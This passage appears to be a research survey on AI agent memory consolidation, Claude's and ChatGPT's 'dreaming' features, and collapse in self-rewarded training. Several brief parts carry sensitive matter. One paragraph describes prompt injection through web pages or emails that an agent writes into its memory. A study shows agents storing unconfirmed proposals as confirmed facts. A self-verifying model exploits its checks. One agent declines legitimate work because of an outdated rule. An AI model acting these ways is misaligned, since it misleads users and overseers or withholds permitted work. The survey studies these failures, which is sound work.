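Sometimes the model groups episodes that don't belong together. After ten passes over the 19 puzzles, which covered all six rules, the store held a single note. It covered only one rule: treat the largest object as a frame, erase it and everything outside it, then hollow out whatever is inside. On a new puzzle that only required erasing every object of one colour, GPT-5.4 followed the note, produced an empty grid and failed all ten tests. Without notes, it passed all ten with an eight-line program. The model can eventually tell the six rules apart. When it could choose what to keep, it ended up with examples of all six, but only after seeing 568 puzzles.

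In other cases, rewriting removes the conditions under which a lesson applies. One run started with ten notes by GPT-5.4 on household chores, which the much smaller GPT-5-nano then rewrote 200 times. By the end, 21 of the 38 notes contained an instruction to always light the target with the desk lamp. This is good advice for tasks that involve examining something under a lamp, but only 8 of the 48 test tasks did. The notes had also lost the useful point that an agent can cool an object without putting it inside the fridge. The strongest of the three agents that used these notes fell from 41 successes to 22, compared with 19 without notes.

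In one WebShop example, a note told the agent to keep turning to the next page of results until a suitable item appeared, without defining "suitable". When the researchers removed this note and left the other seven alone, GPT-5.4-mini went from 7 successful purchases in 50 to 14, and GPT-5-mini from 18 to 23. Both models turned fewer than half as many pages as before. These are single runs, but the change in behaviour is what one would expect. A human reviewer could easily have approved the note, since it sounds like common sense.

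The third failure occurs when recent episodes are too similar. When the researchers repeatedly gave the model puzzles from one family, it still solved exact repeats but failed on simple variations. One of the ScienceWorld notes has the same fault. It recommends testing "unknown substance B" in a circuit before sorting it into a box, which helps little when the substance has a different name.

Importance scores did not prevent any of this. ExpeL, an older method, has the model vote for notes it finds valuable. Its top note began as specific advice about examining one object with another and ended, 200 updates later, as advice to prefer actions that advance the current goal. By then it had 99 votes, most of them cast for earlier text, because a note kept its votes when the model replaced its text. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes a method that instead counts how many times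 an agent has independently arrived at the same lesson, and carries this count over when lessons merge.

Most of these experiments used successful episodes, but a deployed agent also records its failures. In a run of 200 puzzles, the researchers included failed attempts, hoping the model would learn what to avoid. The model finished with five notes, two of which described a kind of puzzle that did not exist. The researchers traced the invented puzzle type to a line of code that recurred in the failed programs.

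### Why this is not catastrophic forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting happens when a model's weights are changed to suit new tasks. A model that rewrites its own notes can get worse even when its weights and tasks stay the same. Replay counters forgetting by mixing old and new material, but mixing several kinds of task in one update made the notes worse, because the model merged lessons that should have stayed separate. The notes also filled up with confidently worded statements that had never been true, which is a different problem from the gaps that forgetting leaves.

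Zhang and colleagues give another, weaker reason, which is that the same episodes do more harm when presented one after another than all at once. The tests of SuRe showed the same effect in weights. Something close to forgetting can also happen in notes. On a sequence of fifteen ScienceWorld tasks, a store of notes that the model revised from task to task ended 203 points behind notes written afresh for each task.

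### Keeping the episodes

If revising notes destroys information, one precaution is to keep the episodes they came from. In ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini completed 52% of tasks without memory and 91% with a simple log of past episodes in its context. With notes from ACE, Agent Workflow Memory and Dynamic Cheatsheet, it completed 75%, 69% and 57%. All three methods helped, but less than the log of the episodes they summarised. A model had condensed each episode for the log, but unlike the notes, the entries were never merged or rewritten afterwards.

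*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) reports a smaller difference in the same direction. Across three benchmarks and three models, agents averaged 53.5% with stored episodes, 49.0% with stored lessons and 49.3% with both. The paper's own method reached 59.9%. It stores only episodes and, when guidance seems useful, writes some for the current task, then discards it. Storing this guidance for later tasks lowered success in all four settings tested, by 3.3 to 28.0 points.

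Wang and colleagues acknowledge that keeping only episodes does not remove every error. Actions an agent took because of a bad lesson, such as the shop agent's late refunds, stay on record, and a model can learn the same lesson from them again. Stored episodes are good evidence of what the agent did, but someone still has to judge whether it should have done it.

Episodes also accumulate without limit, and Zhang and colleagues accept that agents will eventually have to compress them. An agent can still keep the originals on disk, outside its context. *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026) describes an agent that revises its notes but leaves the recorded history untouched, so it can re-examine earlier conclusions. The survey *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) recommends that notes keep links to their supporting evidence.

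*What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) makes a theoretical case for keeping the original records. If each summary replaces its source, the next one starts with the errors already introduced, and a mistaken note also affects which notes the agent looks up next. The paper therefore predicts that errors will grow faster than the number of summaries, whereas a system with the originals can recover a detail when it needs one. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) followed notes through repeated consolidation and found that more and more of them altered details a reviewer would care about, such as the time of an event or whether it was planned, uncertain or had really happened. Other conditions also varied between rounds, so this doesn't prove that consolidation caused the changes.

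### When consolidation helped

The decline can be avoided. In the puzzle experiment, a model that had to consolidate after every 32 episodes scored 59.0% at the end, no lower than its score a quarter of the way through. When it had to consolidate after every episode, it ended at 43.2%. The model still scored much higher with the raw episodes, but these results suggest that an agent should consolidate rarely and with plenty of material to compare.

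Results also depend on the method and the model. Zhang and colleagues tested seven published methods, and each one's score fell from its peak in at least one setting. The drops ranged from 50 points for ACE on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday apps, to zero for a system called LangMem on WebShop with Claude Sonnet 5. ACE's drop is surprising because its designers had it add small, separate notes instead of regenerating the whole text, in order to preserve earlier information.

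The strongest counterexample is *Auto-Dreamer* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which trained a model specifically to consolidate notes. An agent adds notes after each session. Every eight or ten sessions, the trained model takes the notes the agent has recently written or used, looks up the original episodes where necessary, and replaces those notes with a smaller set. During training, the model earned a reward when its notes helped an agent succeed at tasks, and a further reward when each note made a difference.

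On ScienceWorld, the agent succeeded in 41.1% of tasks, compared with 28.7% without memory. The same procedure with an untrained model reached 31.4%, so most of the gain came from training on results. Its memory store was less than a tenth the size of the next best method's.

In one case, consolidation removed an error. The task was to find the animals with the longest and shortest lifespans, and the agent's original notes were inconsistent about whether the crocodile or the sea turtle lived longest. They also included an instruction to focus on an "adult and baby elephant". The agent tried to select an "adult adult elephant", which did not exist, and repeated the attempt 16 times. With the consolidated notes, which included an instruction to compare the lifespans of the animals listed, it finished in three steps.

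Timing mattered here as well. On ScienceWorld, consolidating after every ten sessions worked better than consolidating after every session or every twenty. The trained model also sometimes generalised too much. In one household task, the agent had to examine an alarm clock under a lamp, and the untrained model's notes included where such objects were. The trained model had replaced these details with a general procedure for examining objects, and the agent kept searching the wrong desk. The original episodes were still in the log, which the consolidating model could read but the agent could not.

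## Memory consolidation between sessions in Claude and ChatGPT

Anthropic and OpenAI both have products that consolidate text memories in the background, a process both companies call dreaming. Neither version changes a model's weights. Anthropic's product creates a new set of notes, which a software developer can reject before any agent uses it. ChatGPT starts using its consolidated memories immediately, and the user can correct them later.

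### One job in Anthropic's dreaming

Anthropic announced dreaming, a feature of its Managed Agents service, on 6 May 2026, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026). Managed Agents runs Claude-based agents for other companies' developers. Each session, or run of an agent, starts with an empty context, but a developer can attach a *memory store*, a folder of text files that the agent reads and edits while it works. Because agents write these notes piecemeal, a store fills up with duplicates, contradictions and outdated entries over many sessions, according to Anthropic's documentation for the feature, *Dreams*.

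One dream tidies one store:

1. The developer chooses the store, between 1 and 100 transcripts of past sessions, and a Claude model to do the work. Optional instructions can tell the model what to concentrate on or what to leave alone.
2. The system copies the store, and the model reorganises the copy using the transcripts. It merges duplicates, replaces outdated or contradicted entries with the latest value, and adds patterns it finds across sessions.
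3. After anything from a few minutes to a few hours, the developer has two stores, the original and the new one. The job never alters the original.
4. The developer looks through the new store, then either attaches it to future sessions or discards it.

Suppose the shop agent's memory store contains two notes that refunds end after thirty days and a newer note, based on a customer's false claim, that they end after sixty. A dream should merge the first two. If it then keeps the latest value, it will keep the false sixty-day limit. The model may detect that the claim came from a customer, but the procedure doesn't require it to check with the shop.

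The last step works as a check only if the developer reviews the new store. According to Anthropic's launch post, *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), developers can let updates happen automatically or review changes before they take effect. The sample code in the documentation attaches the new store to a session as soon as the dream ends. A developer who ran this code every night without looking at the results would have unverified consolidation.

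In mid-November 2026, dreaming was still a research preview. In June it had supported three models, and Anthropic had given access on request. By November it supported ten models, and the documentation no longer included the instruction to request access. The limit was still 100 transcripts per dream.

Rollback is easy at first, because the developer can reattach the original store, but it gets harder once agents have added useful notes to the new one. For single entries, the system saves a version at every change and keeps it for at least 30 days, according to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*. There is no restore command, so the developer has to copy the old text back. The deletions and merges in Claude's dreaming can be undone as long as the developer keeps the original store, although *Remember Before You're Asked* (2026), which proposes a rival method, describes them as permanent.

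The same paper makes a fairer criticism, that dreaming does not test whether the new notes help with later requests. Anthropic's launch post reports that agents at Harvey, a legal software company, completed about six times as many tasks with dreaming in Harvey's tests. The post doesn't give the starting rate, so the rise could be from 2% to 12% or from 15% to 90%.

### Checking notes against the transcripts

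Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) points out that an agent has to decide what to write down before it knows what will matter. Dreaming lets a model return to the notes later, when it has the full record. 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude kept notes while playing the video game *Pokémon Red*.

To progress, Claude had to cross a cave from west to east. It used a nearby building as a landmark but wrote in its notes that the building was east of the cave, when it was to the west. So when Claude left the building, it noted that it had finished the cave. It then fell down a one-way slope that led back to the earlier road, and decided that it must have walked too far west. It fell three times and never reached the next city. When Anthropic ran a dream on the same notes, Claude compared them with the transcripts and corrected the mistake.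 With the new notes, it went back to the cave and reached the city.

This single example doesn't show how often dreams catch such errors. It is also a favorable case for the method, because the game's transcripts contained evidence of where the building really was. If a customer made a false claim about refunds, the transcript would show only that the customer had made it.

Claude's notes are most useful when it finds out whether it was right. In another of Anthropic's tests, Claude answered a series of database questions and saw the correct answer after each. 박 (2026) reports in *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* that notes raised the average score of Claude Opus 5.5 from 0.655 to 0.838. An older model, Sonnet 4.6, mostly recorded untested guesses. Opus 5 usually recorded a rule and how it knew the rule was right, which would also help a human reviewer.

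Anthropic also used dreaming to build a wiki, a set of linked pages, from about 350,000 company files. On 25 questions, the share of marking criteria that Claude met using only the wiki rose from 13% to 48% over 128 dreaming sessions. Claude met 53% by searching the original files and 61% by searching them with the wiki's help.

In a legal task, several agents wrote to one shared table of contract terms, overwrote each other's entries and left some terms out. The resulting brief covered only 41 of 57 required facts. Claude then revised the instructions to give each contract its own page, written by one agent and quoting the terms word for word, and coverage improved. The developer of a deployed agent would need a similar list of required facts to discover that any were missing.

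### ChatGPT's background profile

ChatGPT's first memory feature, from April 2024, saved separate facts during a conversation. The facts went out of date and could contradict each other. Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works* quotes OpenAI's example of a user whose memories included both a sprained ankle and training for a marathon.

In April 2025 OpenAI added the first version of dreaming, a background process that uses past chats to work out what ChatGPT should remember. A new architecture, introduced on 4 June 2026, keeps a profile in ordinary prose, with sections for subjects such as work and travel, and revises it as new chats arrive or time passes. OpenAI's *Dreaming* gives the example of a memory that a user is going to Singapore in July, which later becomes a memory that the user went there in July 2026. OpenAI doesn't explain how the process chooses between conflicting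 statements or what checks it applies.

OpenAI scored the system on three abilities, and The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* gives most of the figures. Recall of facts about the user rose from 41.5% in 2024 to 67.9% in 2025 and 82.8% in 2026. The score for following preferences, such as suggesting vegetarian meals to a vegetarian, rose from 31.4% in 2024 to 71.3% in 2026, and razomua.media's *ChatGPT Now "Dreams" in the Background* puts the 2025 score at 55.3%. The score for staying current, which means answering correctly when the passage of time matters, rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% in 2026.

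These are large gains on OpenAI's own tests, but the tests measure how well ChatGPT answers, and a false entry in a profile can go undetected if no question depends on it. The new version still fails about a quarter of the questions about staying current.

Users can read a summary of the profile, highlight a passage and type a correction, or select "Don't mention this again". The last option makes ChatGPT less likely to bring the subject up but does not delete the source, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. The summary leaves out some of what ChatGPT can use. To remove information completely, a user may have to delete it from the summary, the saved memories, old chats, stored files and connected apps. Users can switch from the new system back to the list of saved memories where that option is available.

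Research on ChatGPT's earlier memory suggests that most entries were accurate but that users rarely asked for them. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) found that 84% of entries, on average, shared wording with something the user had written, though some went slightly beyond what the user meant. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), only 4.64% of 7,051 memory updates followed a direct command from the user. A system that combines many chats into a profile can infer more, so it may be less accurate than the earlier memory.

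### Review before use and correction afterwards

Reviewing a new store before it is used stops a false note from affecting anyone, if the reviewer recognises that the note is false. Anthropic's developers can see the whole new store and compare it with the old one. But a store can hold 10,000 memories, and the developer often doesn't know the facts behind them. A developer who reads that a client prefers to pay quarterly can judge whether the note is clear, but has to open the transcript or ask the client to find out whether it is true.

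The person a ChatGPT profile describes usually knows the facts much better than ChatGPT does. But ChatGPT can use a false entry for months before the user opens the summary page, if the user ever does. According to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own*, people can quickly spot a wrong fact they stated themselves, but a wrong assumption can shape every later answer and is much harder to notice. Users also have little reason to correct an entry that is wrong but flattering. Even after a correction, the error could return, because the chats it came from remain unless the user deletes them.

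*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, recommends human review or automated tests before every change to an agent's memory, because a dream (a memory consolidation run) that resolves a conflict wrongly can make the agent worse without anyone noticing. These checks are worthwhile, but they can miss some kinds of bad notes.

One problem is a false entry that looks like an ordinary fact. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined the memories of two personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, for proposals that the user had never acknowledged. Of the proposals the agents had stored, 86–100% appeared as confirmed information. For example, an assistant might suggest a Thursday flight, get no answer, and later have a note that the user is flying on Thursday. The note is specific and plausible, so a reviewer who reads only the notes would have no reason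 to doubt it. The study did not cover Claude's or ChatGPT's dreaming, where the rate may differ.

Outsiders can also plant instructions for an agent in the web pages, emails and other material it reads. i-SCOOP's *Claude Managed Agents memory* warns that such text can lead an agent to write harmful content into its own memory, where it would affect later sessions. A dream that checks the resulting note against the transcript will find the same text there, and may then reword the note until it looks like something the agent learned from its work.

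Developers can reduce this risk by making shared stores read-only for agents that handle outside material. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* also describes a log that developers can use to trace a note to the agent and session that wrote it. After a dream, though, a reviewer may have to trace the note through the original store. ChatGPT users face a similar problem because the profile can draw on connected email accounts, which contain text written by other people.

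### Lessons that were right once

A lesson can also be correct when a reviewer approves it but become wrong or unnecessary later. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites a study in which the facts changed after an agent had learned them. An agent that only added to its memory scored 0.21, while one with no memory scored 0.31. Replacing old entries with the latest value should help, but only if the change appears in a transcript.

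Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, tracked the rules in one personal system for six weeks. Three AI tools worked every day on a collection of files about job applications, language study and household administration. When an agent made a mistake that could recur, the policy was to add a written rule or an automatic check. Agents could suggest changes to the rules, but Hassanzadeh Aliabadi had to approve each one.

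The record contains 118 failures. Written rules fixed 23 of them and code fixed 38. In the other 57 cases, someone only corrected the affected file. Nothing removed old rules automatically, and the rule text tripled from about 4,900 to 15,100 words, even though a manual clear-out had cut it by a third. Outdated documentation was the largest category, with 48 failures, but 35 of these came from a single day of audits. Without that day, outdated documentation accounts for 13 of the remaining 83 failures.

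Those audits resemble a dream in that a model compares written notes with the record. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi tested them on 47 statements already known to be out of date. A single audit by Claude Sonnet 5.5 found about half, and three together found 30. Nine audits by three models all missed the same 12. Together, the models found 30 of the 37 statements that contradicted another current file, but only 2 of the 5 that required reading the files' history. At least 93% of what each audit reported was correct, so their main weakness was missing outdated statements. The results may overstate the audits' ability, because 22 of the 47 statements came from an earlier audit by a language model.

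To find out whether old fixes still mattered, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recreated five past failures in copies of the system from just before each fix. Sonnet 5.5 attempted each task three times without the fix and three times with it.

| Past failure | Fix | Failures without the fix | Failures with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving old totals in place after adding a how-to file | Automatic check | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
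| Quoting a decision that a later entry had reversed | Written rule | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Using a forbidden dash in a cover letter | Automatic check | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Erasing unsaved notes | Block on the command | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Greatly overestimating how long a task would take | Written rule | Agent declined the task | Agent declined the task |

The evidence for the paper's title is weaker than the table suggests. In the cover-letter test, a written ban on the dash stayed in place throughout, and in the test with unsaved notes, the agent never tried the dangerous command. Only the second row shows the agent managing without a written rule that had been removed, in three runs. The original failures also involved other models, so the agent's success may have little to do with models improving over time.

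The agent declined the last task because another rule required it to put off inessential work when a deadline was near. The copies contained old deadlines, but the agent read the current date from the computer's clock, so the deadlines looked imminent. This was a flaw in the test, but it also shows that a sensible rule can block legitimate work when circumstances change.

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi designed the system, wrote most of the fixes, chose the tests and settled disagreements about how to classify the failures. The study covers one person's files, and even the clearest result, three failures out of three compared with none out of two, could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

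Still, the test can find unnecessary rules that a review of notes and transcripts would probably miss. If an agent follows an unnecessary rule and nothing goes wrong, the transcripts look the same as if the rule had prevented a mistake. To tell the difference, someone has to run the task without the rule. All 30 of these runs took ten minutes and cost about $3.55. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi suggests recording which model version made each rule necessary, and repeating the test when the model changes.

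## Training a model on answers it has marked itself

Dreaming in Claude and ChatGPT changes only stored text, whereas training a model on its own answers changes its weights. In 2025 two research groups tested a method in which a language model trains on questions without an answer key and treats its own most common answer to each question as correct. When that answer is wrong, the error goes straight into the weights. Accuracy on mathematics problems rose quickly at first, often as fast as in training with the correct answers, but in some long runs it then collapsed.

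### Rewarding agreement

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, call the method test-time reinforcement learning, because the model trains on the test questions themselves. For each question, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The model writes 64 answers. Its output is partly random, so the answers differ.
2. A program extracts the final result from each answer and counts them. The most common result becomes the label, whether or not it is right.
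3. Each answer that matches the label earns a reward of 1, and every other answer earns 0.
4. Training adjusts the weights to make answers with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely. To save computing, it uses only 32 of the 64 answers.
5. The updated model votes again in the next round.

With this method, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model for mathematics, improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems. Its average over four tests rose from 31.1% to 54.9%, although its score on one of them, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell slightly. In a run with a smaller model, single answers after training were over 20 points more accurate than the majority vote before training, so the model had learned to do more than repeat its original votes.

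*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) tested nearly the same method on three sets of mathematics problems. On two of them, the method's best results matched those of training with the correct answers.

These gains are surprising because many of the labels were wrong. When Zuo and colleagues began training on AIME 2024, the vote picked the right answer to only 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the rewards matched those an answer key would have given. The model's wrong answers were scattered, so even when the label was wrong, most of them didn't match it and correctly received no reward.

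The 92% figure doesn't show that training makes correct answers more likely. Suppose that all 32 answers to a question are wrong and five of them match the label. The other 27 are rightly marked wrong, so 84% of the rewards are the same as they would be with an answer key. But training makes only the five matching answers more likely, and they are also wrong.

### Nine votes on one question

Take a question with two possible answers, and suppose the model is right with probability $p$ each time it answers. A majority of nine votes is wrong if at most four are right, which happens with probability

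$$\sum_{k=0}^{4} \binom{9}{k} p^k (1-p)^{9-k}$$

| Chance that one answer is right | Chance that the majority of nine is wrong |
|---|---|
| 60% | 26.7% |
| 50% | 50.0% |
| 40% | 73.3% |
| 30% | 90.1% |
| 20% | 98.0% |

If the model is right 40% of the time, rewarding its majority answer means rewarding a wrong answer in about 73% of rounds. This tends to lower $p$, the model's chance of being right, which makes the next majority even more likely to be wrong. If the model is right 60% of the time, the same rule helps. Unlike training with an answer key, the rule never rewards a correct answer that is in the minority.

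The calculation assumes that the nine answers are independent draws with the same chance of being right. This is a fair description of repeated sampling from one model with fixed weights. But the votes aren't independent evidence about the truth, since they all come from the same model with the same misconceptions. More votes therefore don't help. With 65 votes at $p = 0.4$, the majority would be wrong about 95% of the time. (With more than two possible answers, the right one only has to be the most common, so a model that is right 20% of the time can still get a correct label if its errors are scattered.)

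Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, works out the average push that training gives. For three votes it is proportional to

$$F = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

where a positive value means a push towards the right answer. $F$ is negative when $p$ is below one half and positive when it is above. It shrinks to zero as $p$ approaches 0 or 1, so a model that has become nearly certain of a wrong answer gets almost no further push in either direction. The error stays where it is.

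Chance matters while the outcome is undecided. A few lucky votes could lift the model from 40% to above 50%, after which the rule would work in its favour. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, tested three models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two answers started out close, random variation in the early votes largely decided which would win. They counted a question as settled once one answer reached a probability of 95%. Among the 1,792 questions that settled in the sets trained for 300 steps, no other answer later overtook the winner.

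In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 25 mathematics questions, one at a time, rewarding confidence instead of agreement. On 22 of them, the model only became more confident in the answer it had preferred at the start, whether that answer was right or wrong.

### Agreement rises and accuracy falls

Shafayat and colleagues saw the collapse on DAPO, their hardest collection, of about 17,000 problems. Accuracy on separate tests rose for 400 to 600 training steps and then fell sharply, while training with true answers kept improving the model. As accuracy fell, the model's agreement with itself jumped. By step 1,200, the model produced incoherent text followed by the answer "1" to every question.

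The reward measures only agreement, so a model that always answers "1" gets the maximum reward. When the model collapsed, its output also diverged sharply from the original model's. An operator could measure both changes without an answer key, but they happened as accuracy fell, so they may give little advance warning.

He and colleagues compared five rewards that a model can compute from its own output, and accuracy rose and then fell with all of them. A reward based on the probability of the whole answer also led to very short answers, and rewards for low uncertainty led to repetition. Even with the most stable settings they could find, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

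The number of questions made a large difference. In runs of 600 steps, models that trained on 32 or 128 questions stayed stable, while those that trained on 512 or more collapsed. Ding's explanation is that a network learns partly through weights that matter for one question and partly through weights that affect all of them, such as a general leaning towards a certain number. With $N$ questions, each gets only $1/N$ of the training, but the shared leaning collects a push from every question. A larger collection therefore gives a small random leaning more time to grow before the separate answers settle. In Ding's model, collapse begins at roughly

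$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 \ln(F_{\max}/F_0)}$$

questions. Here $\delta$ is the size of the random leaning at the start, $\lambda$ is how strongly the shared weights affect each answer, $F_0$ is the push at the model's initial confidence and $F_{\max}$ is the largest possible push. The threshold is lower for models that start out unsure.

Ding tested this in a small language model. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse and restoring it brought collapse back, but collapse occurred more often than the theory predicted. A deployed agent keeps meeting new questions, so its situation is probably closer to training on a large collection of questions than on a small one.

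### Scattered and shared errors

A model trains on many questions at once, which the nine-vote example leaves out. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, found that a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. In one model's first batch, 76 questions had a wrong majority, but the combined update still moved the model towards the right answer on 82% of them.

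Wrong votes do little harm if they are wrong in unrelated ways, because their effects cancel out. Wilson and colleagues tested this by reversing some correct rewards and comparing the resulting update with the correct one. Their score is 1 if the two updates point in the same direction, 0 if the directions are unrelated and negative if they are opposed. Reversing 20% of the rewards at random left the score at about 1. Reversing the same share according to answer length cut it to 0.29, and reversing 31% this way cut it to −0.13, so training would have made the model worse.

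An agent's errors in use may well be shared. If customers regularly thank the shop agent for late refunds, the mistakes all point the same way, and more conversations won't cancel them out.

Even scattered errors limit a model's improvement over time. After 20 steps, majority-vote training raised the accuracy of the model's majority answers on 500 problems from 74.7% to 77.2%, while training with true answers raised it to 84.5%. Wilson and colleagues also found that the errors built up slightly faster than purely random ones would.

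### Attempts to prevent the collapse

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Shafayat and colleagues held back 1% of the DAPO dataset, about 170 problems with known answers, and stopped training when accuracy on these problems peaked. This was also close to the best stopping point for the other tests. The method requires a small set of known answers, but the model is never trained on them.

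They also collected votes once, from the original model, and used them as fixed labels, which made training much more stable with similar accuracy. Fixed labels worked less well for Wilson and colleagues. Their fixed labels were nearly as accurate as fresh votes, but training on them produced much less of the improvement that true answers would have given.

A third option was to train only on the easiest third of the problems. The model did not collapse in three passes through them, even when the researchers chose the problems without an answer key, by how strongly the votes agreed. But the model's agreement with the vote soon settled at around 90%, so it had little left to learn from these problems.

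Several later methods try to make voting safer. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a label only when agreement is strong, and also marks some answers as wrong. This can help if strong agreement is usually right across the set of questions, but it doesn't help on questions where the model is biased. In the nine-vote example, with each vote 40% likely to be correct, requiring at least eight matching votes would reject most labels, and about 95% of those it accepted would be wrong. *Co-rewarding* (2025) makes the reward less dependent on the current model and compares different views of the same data, which reduced collapse.

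Another approach is to reward rare answers, to keep the model from settling on one too soon. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, found that this prevented collapse and kept more correct answers among the model's samples, but made any single sample less likely to be right. They also proved that, in their model of training, a method that treats all answers alike cannot turn a wrong majority into a right one.

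*Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov, 2026) reports better results without an answer key. The model learns from the full text of solutions that agree, instead of from a score of 0 or 1. Its accuracy rose by up to 12 points, and its majority vote also became more accurate. The model also solved problems that it had failed in all 32 attempts before training. This is only weak evidence of a new ability, since a model that solves a problem 2% of the time will fail 32 times in a row about half the time.

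Other remedies bring in outside information. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks answers with a tool, whose result can override a popular wrong answer. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) obtains correct answers for selected questions, and an idealised version of its selection method greatly reduced collapse.

He and colleagues tried something in between. Their model had to build an arithmetic expression with a given value and then check its own result, which is much easier than finding the expression. The checks became less accurate around training step 200, as the model found ways to exploit them, but then recovered, and its true success rate kept rising. This works for arithmetic, but a model cannot find out by calculation whether a shop has changed its refund policy.

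### Resetting vision models

Researchers had already seen this kind of collapse in image classifiers that adapt during use. A classifier whose images are degraded by fog or camera noise can update itself without labels. Tent, an influential early method, does this by adjusting some of the classifier's weights to make its predictions more confident. This often helps for a while, but it also makes wrong predictions more confident.

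*RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) tested such methods on streams of 7.5 million images whose distortions changed gradually, ten times as many images as in the longest earlier test of this type. All but one of the recent methods eventually collapsed, meaning that the model became less accurate than the same model without any adaptation.

Their own method, RDumb, adapts the same way as an existing method, ETA, but restores the original weights every 1,000 steps. The table gives average accuracy on the earlier test and on the new streams of medium difficulty.

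| Method | Earlier, shorter test | Long streams |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 1.4% |
| CoTTA, which restores a few random weights at each step | 34.0% | 7.7% |
| ETA | 43.8% | 1.1% |
| EATA, which is ETA with a penalty for moving far from the original weights | 41.8% | 35.4% |
| RDumb, which is ETA with full resets | 46.5% | 38.9% |

ETA looked like one of the best methods until the researchers made the test ten times longer. EATA, the exception among the recent methods, also fell below the unadapted model when they used a different type of network (38.5% against 42.0%). Tracking the size of the weights would not have warned of the collapse in accuracy, because the weights grew dramatically only afterwards.

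Resets don't require anyone to notice that something has gone wrong, and intervals from 500 to 2,000 steps gave similar results. However, *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) shows that accuracy drops sharply after each reset and that the best interval may differ from case to case. It also found the long-run decline in newer methods that steady the training with a slowly changing copy of the model, much like SuRe's slow adapter. The paper's alternative method performed about as well as RDumb and doesn't require choosing a reset interval.

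The drops were brief in RDumb's tests because ETA needed only about 200 steps, or 12,500 images, to adapt again. A personal agent that had spent months learning how its user works could not relearn it so quickly, and might never get another chance to learn some of it.

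## Overnight weight training from a day's work

Models that train on their own majority answers can collapse, because nothing outside them corrects a mistake that most of their answers share. Liu and colleagues' method, Sleep-Time Training, uses a stronger model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to correct an agent's work each night before the agent trains on it. After three nights, a small agent trained this way scored almost twice as high as agents that used other methods.

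### One night's training

Each night's update starts from the current weights and uses only that day's episodes. By Wednesday, the agent retains what it learned on Monday only in its weights, and training on Tuesday's tasks could overwrite it.

In the experiments, a day's work is 20 tasks, and the agent attempts each one four times from the same starting state. The procedure takes the first two attempts at each task, good or bad, and makes a corrected demonstration from each:

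1. GPT-5.6-Luna reads the task, the descriptions of the tools and the agent's attempt. It writes a complete sequence of actions that keeps the sound steps and corrects the others.
2. The procedure resets the simulated services and runs these actions, so GPT-5.6-Luna never invents a tool's reply.
3. If an action fails or a check finds a mistake, GPT-5.6-Luna revises the sequence and the procedure runs it again, for up to 16 rounds.
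4. Demonstrations that pass the checks go into the training set.

Supervised training then makes the actions and replies in these demonstrations more likely. The agent goes through them three times on the first night, twice on the second and once on the third, with one weight update each time.

Copying finished demonstrations doesn't teach an agent to recover from its own mistakes, so the overnight training continues with reinforcement learning. The agent attempts each task twice more. GPT-5.6-Luna finds the earliest faulty step in each attempt, such as a wrong tool call or an unsupported claim, and replaces only that step. The procedure resets the services, repeats the steps before the fault, carries out the replacement and lets the agent finish the task by itself. If the agent goes wrong again, GPT-5.6-Luna makes another repair. This produces a repaired version of each original attempt.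 A separate call to GPT-5.6-Luna gives every run a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure.

Training then compares the runs of the same task, usually four, with each other. The *advantage* of run $i$ is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}$$

where $R_i$ is its reward, $\bar{R}$ is the average reward in the group and $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation. Actions from runs with a positive advantage become more likely, and actions from the others less likely. If both original attempts fail and both repaired ones succeed, the repaired runs get +1 and the originals get −1. Without the repairs, both rewards would be 0 and the agent would learn nothing from the task. A weak agent fails most tasks, so it gains the most from having repaired runs to compare with its own.

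The procedure makes four such updates a night. It limits each one but doesn't penalize moving away from the original model, so small changes can add up from night to night.

### Four days with an invented user

Liu and colleagues tested the method on their own benchmark, STT-Bench, which simulates four days of work for an invented start-up founder. It has 40 families of tasks, such as answering an email or booking a hotel, and 33 simulated services that stand in for Gmail, Slack and others. Twenty families have a different task for each day. The agent trains on the first three days' tasks and is tested on the fourth day's. The other 20 families appear only on the fourth day and involve related but unfamiliar work.

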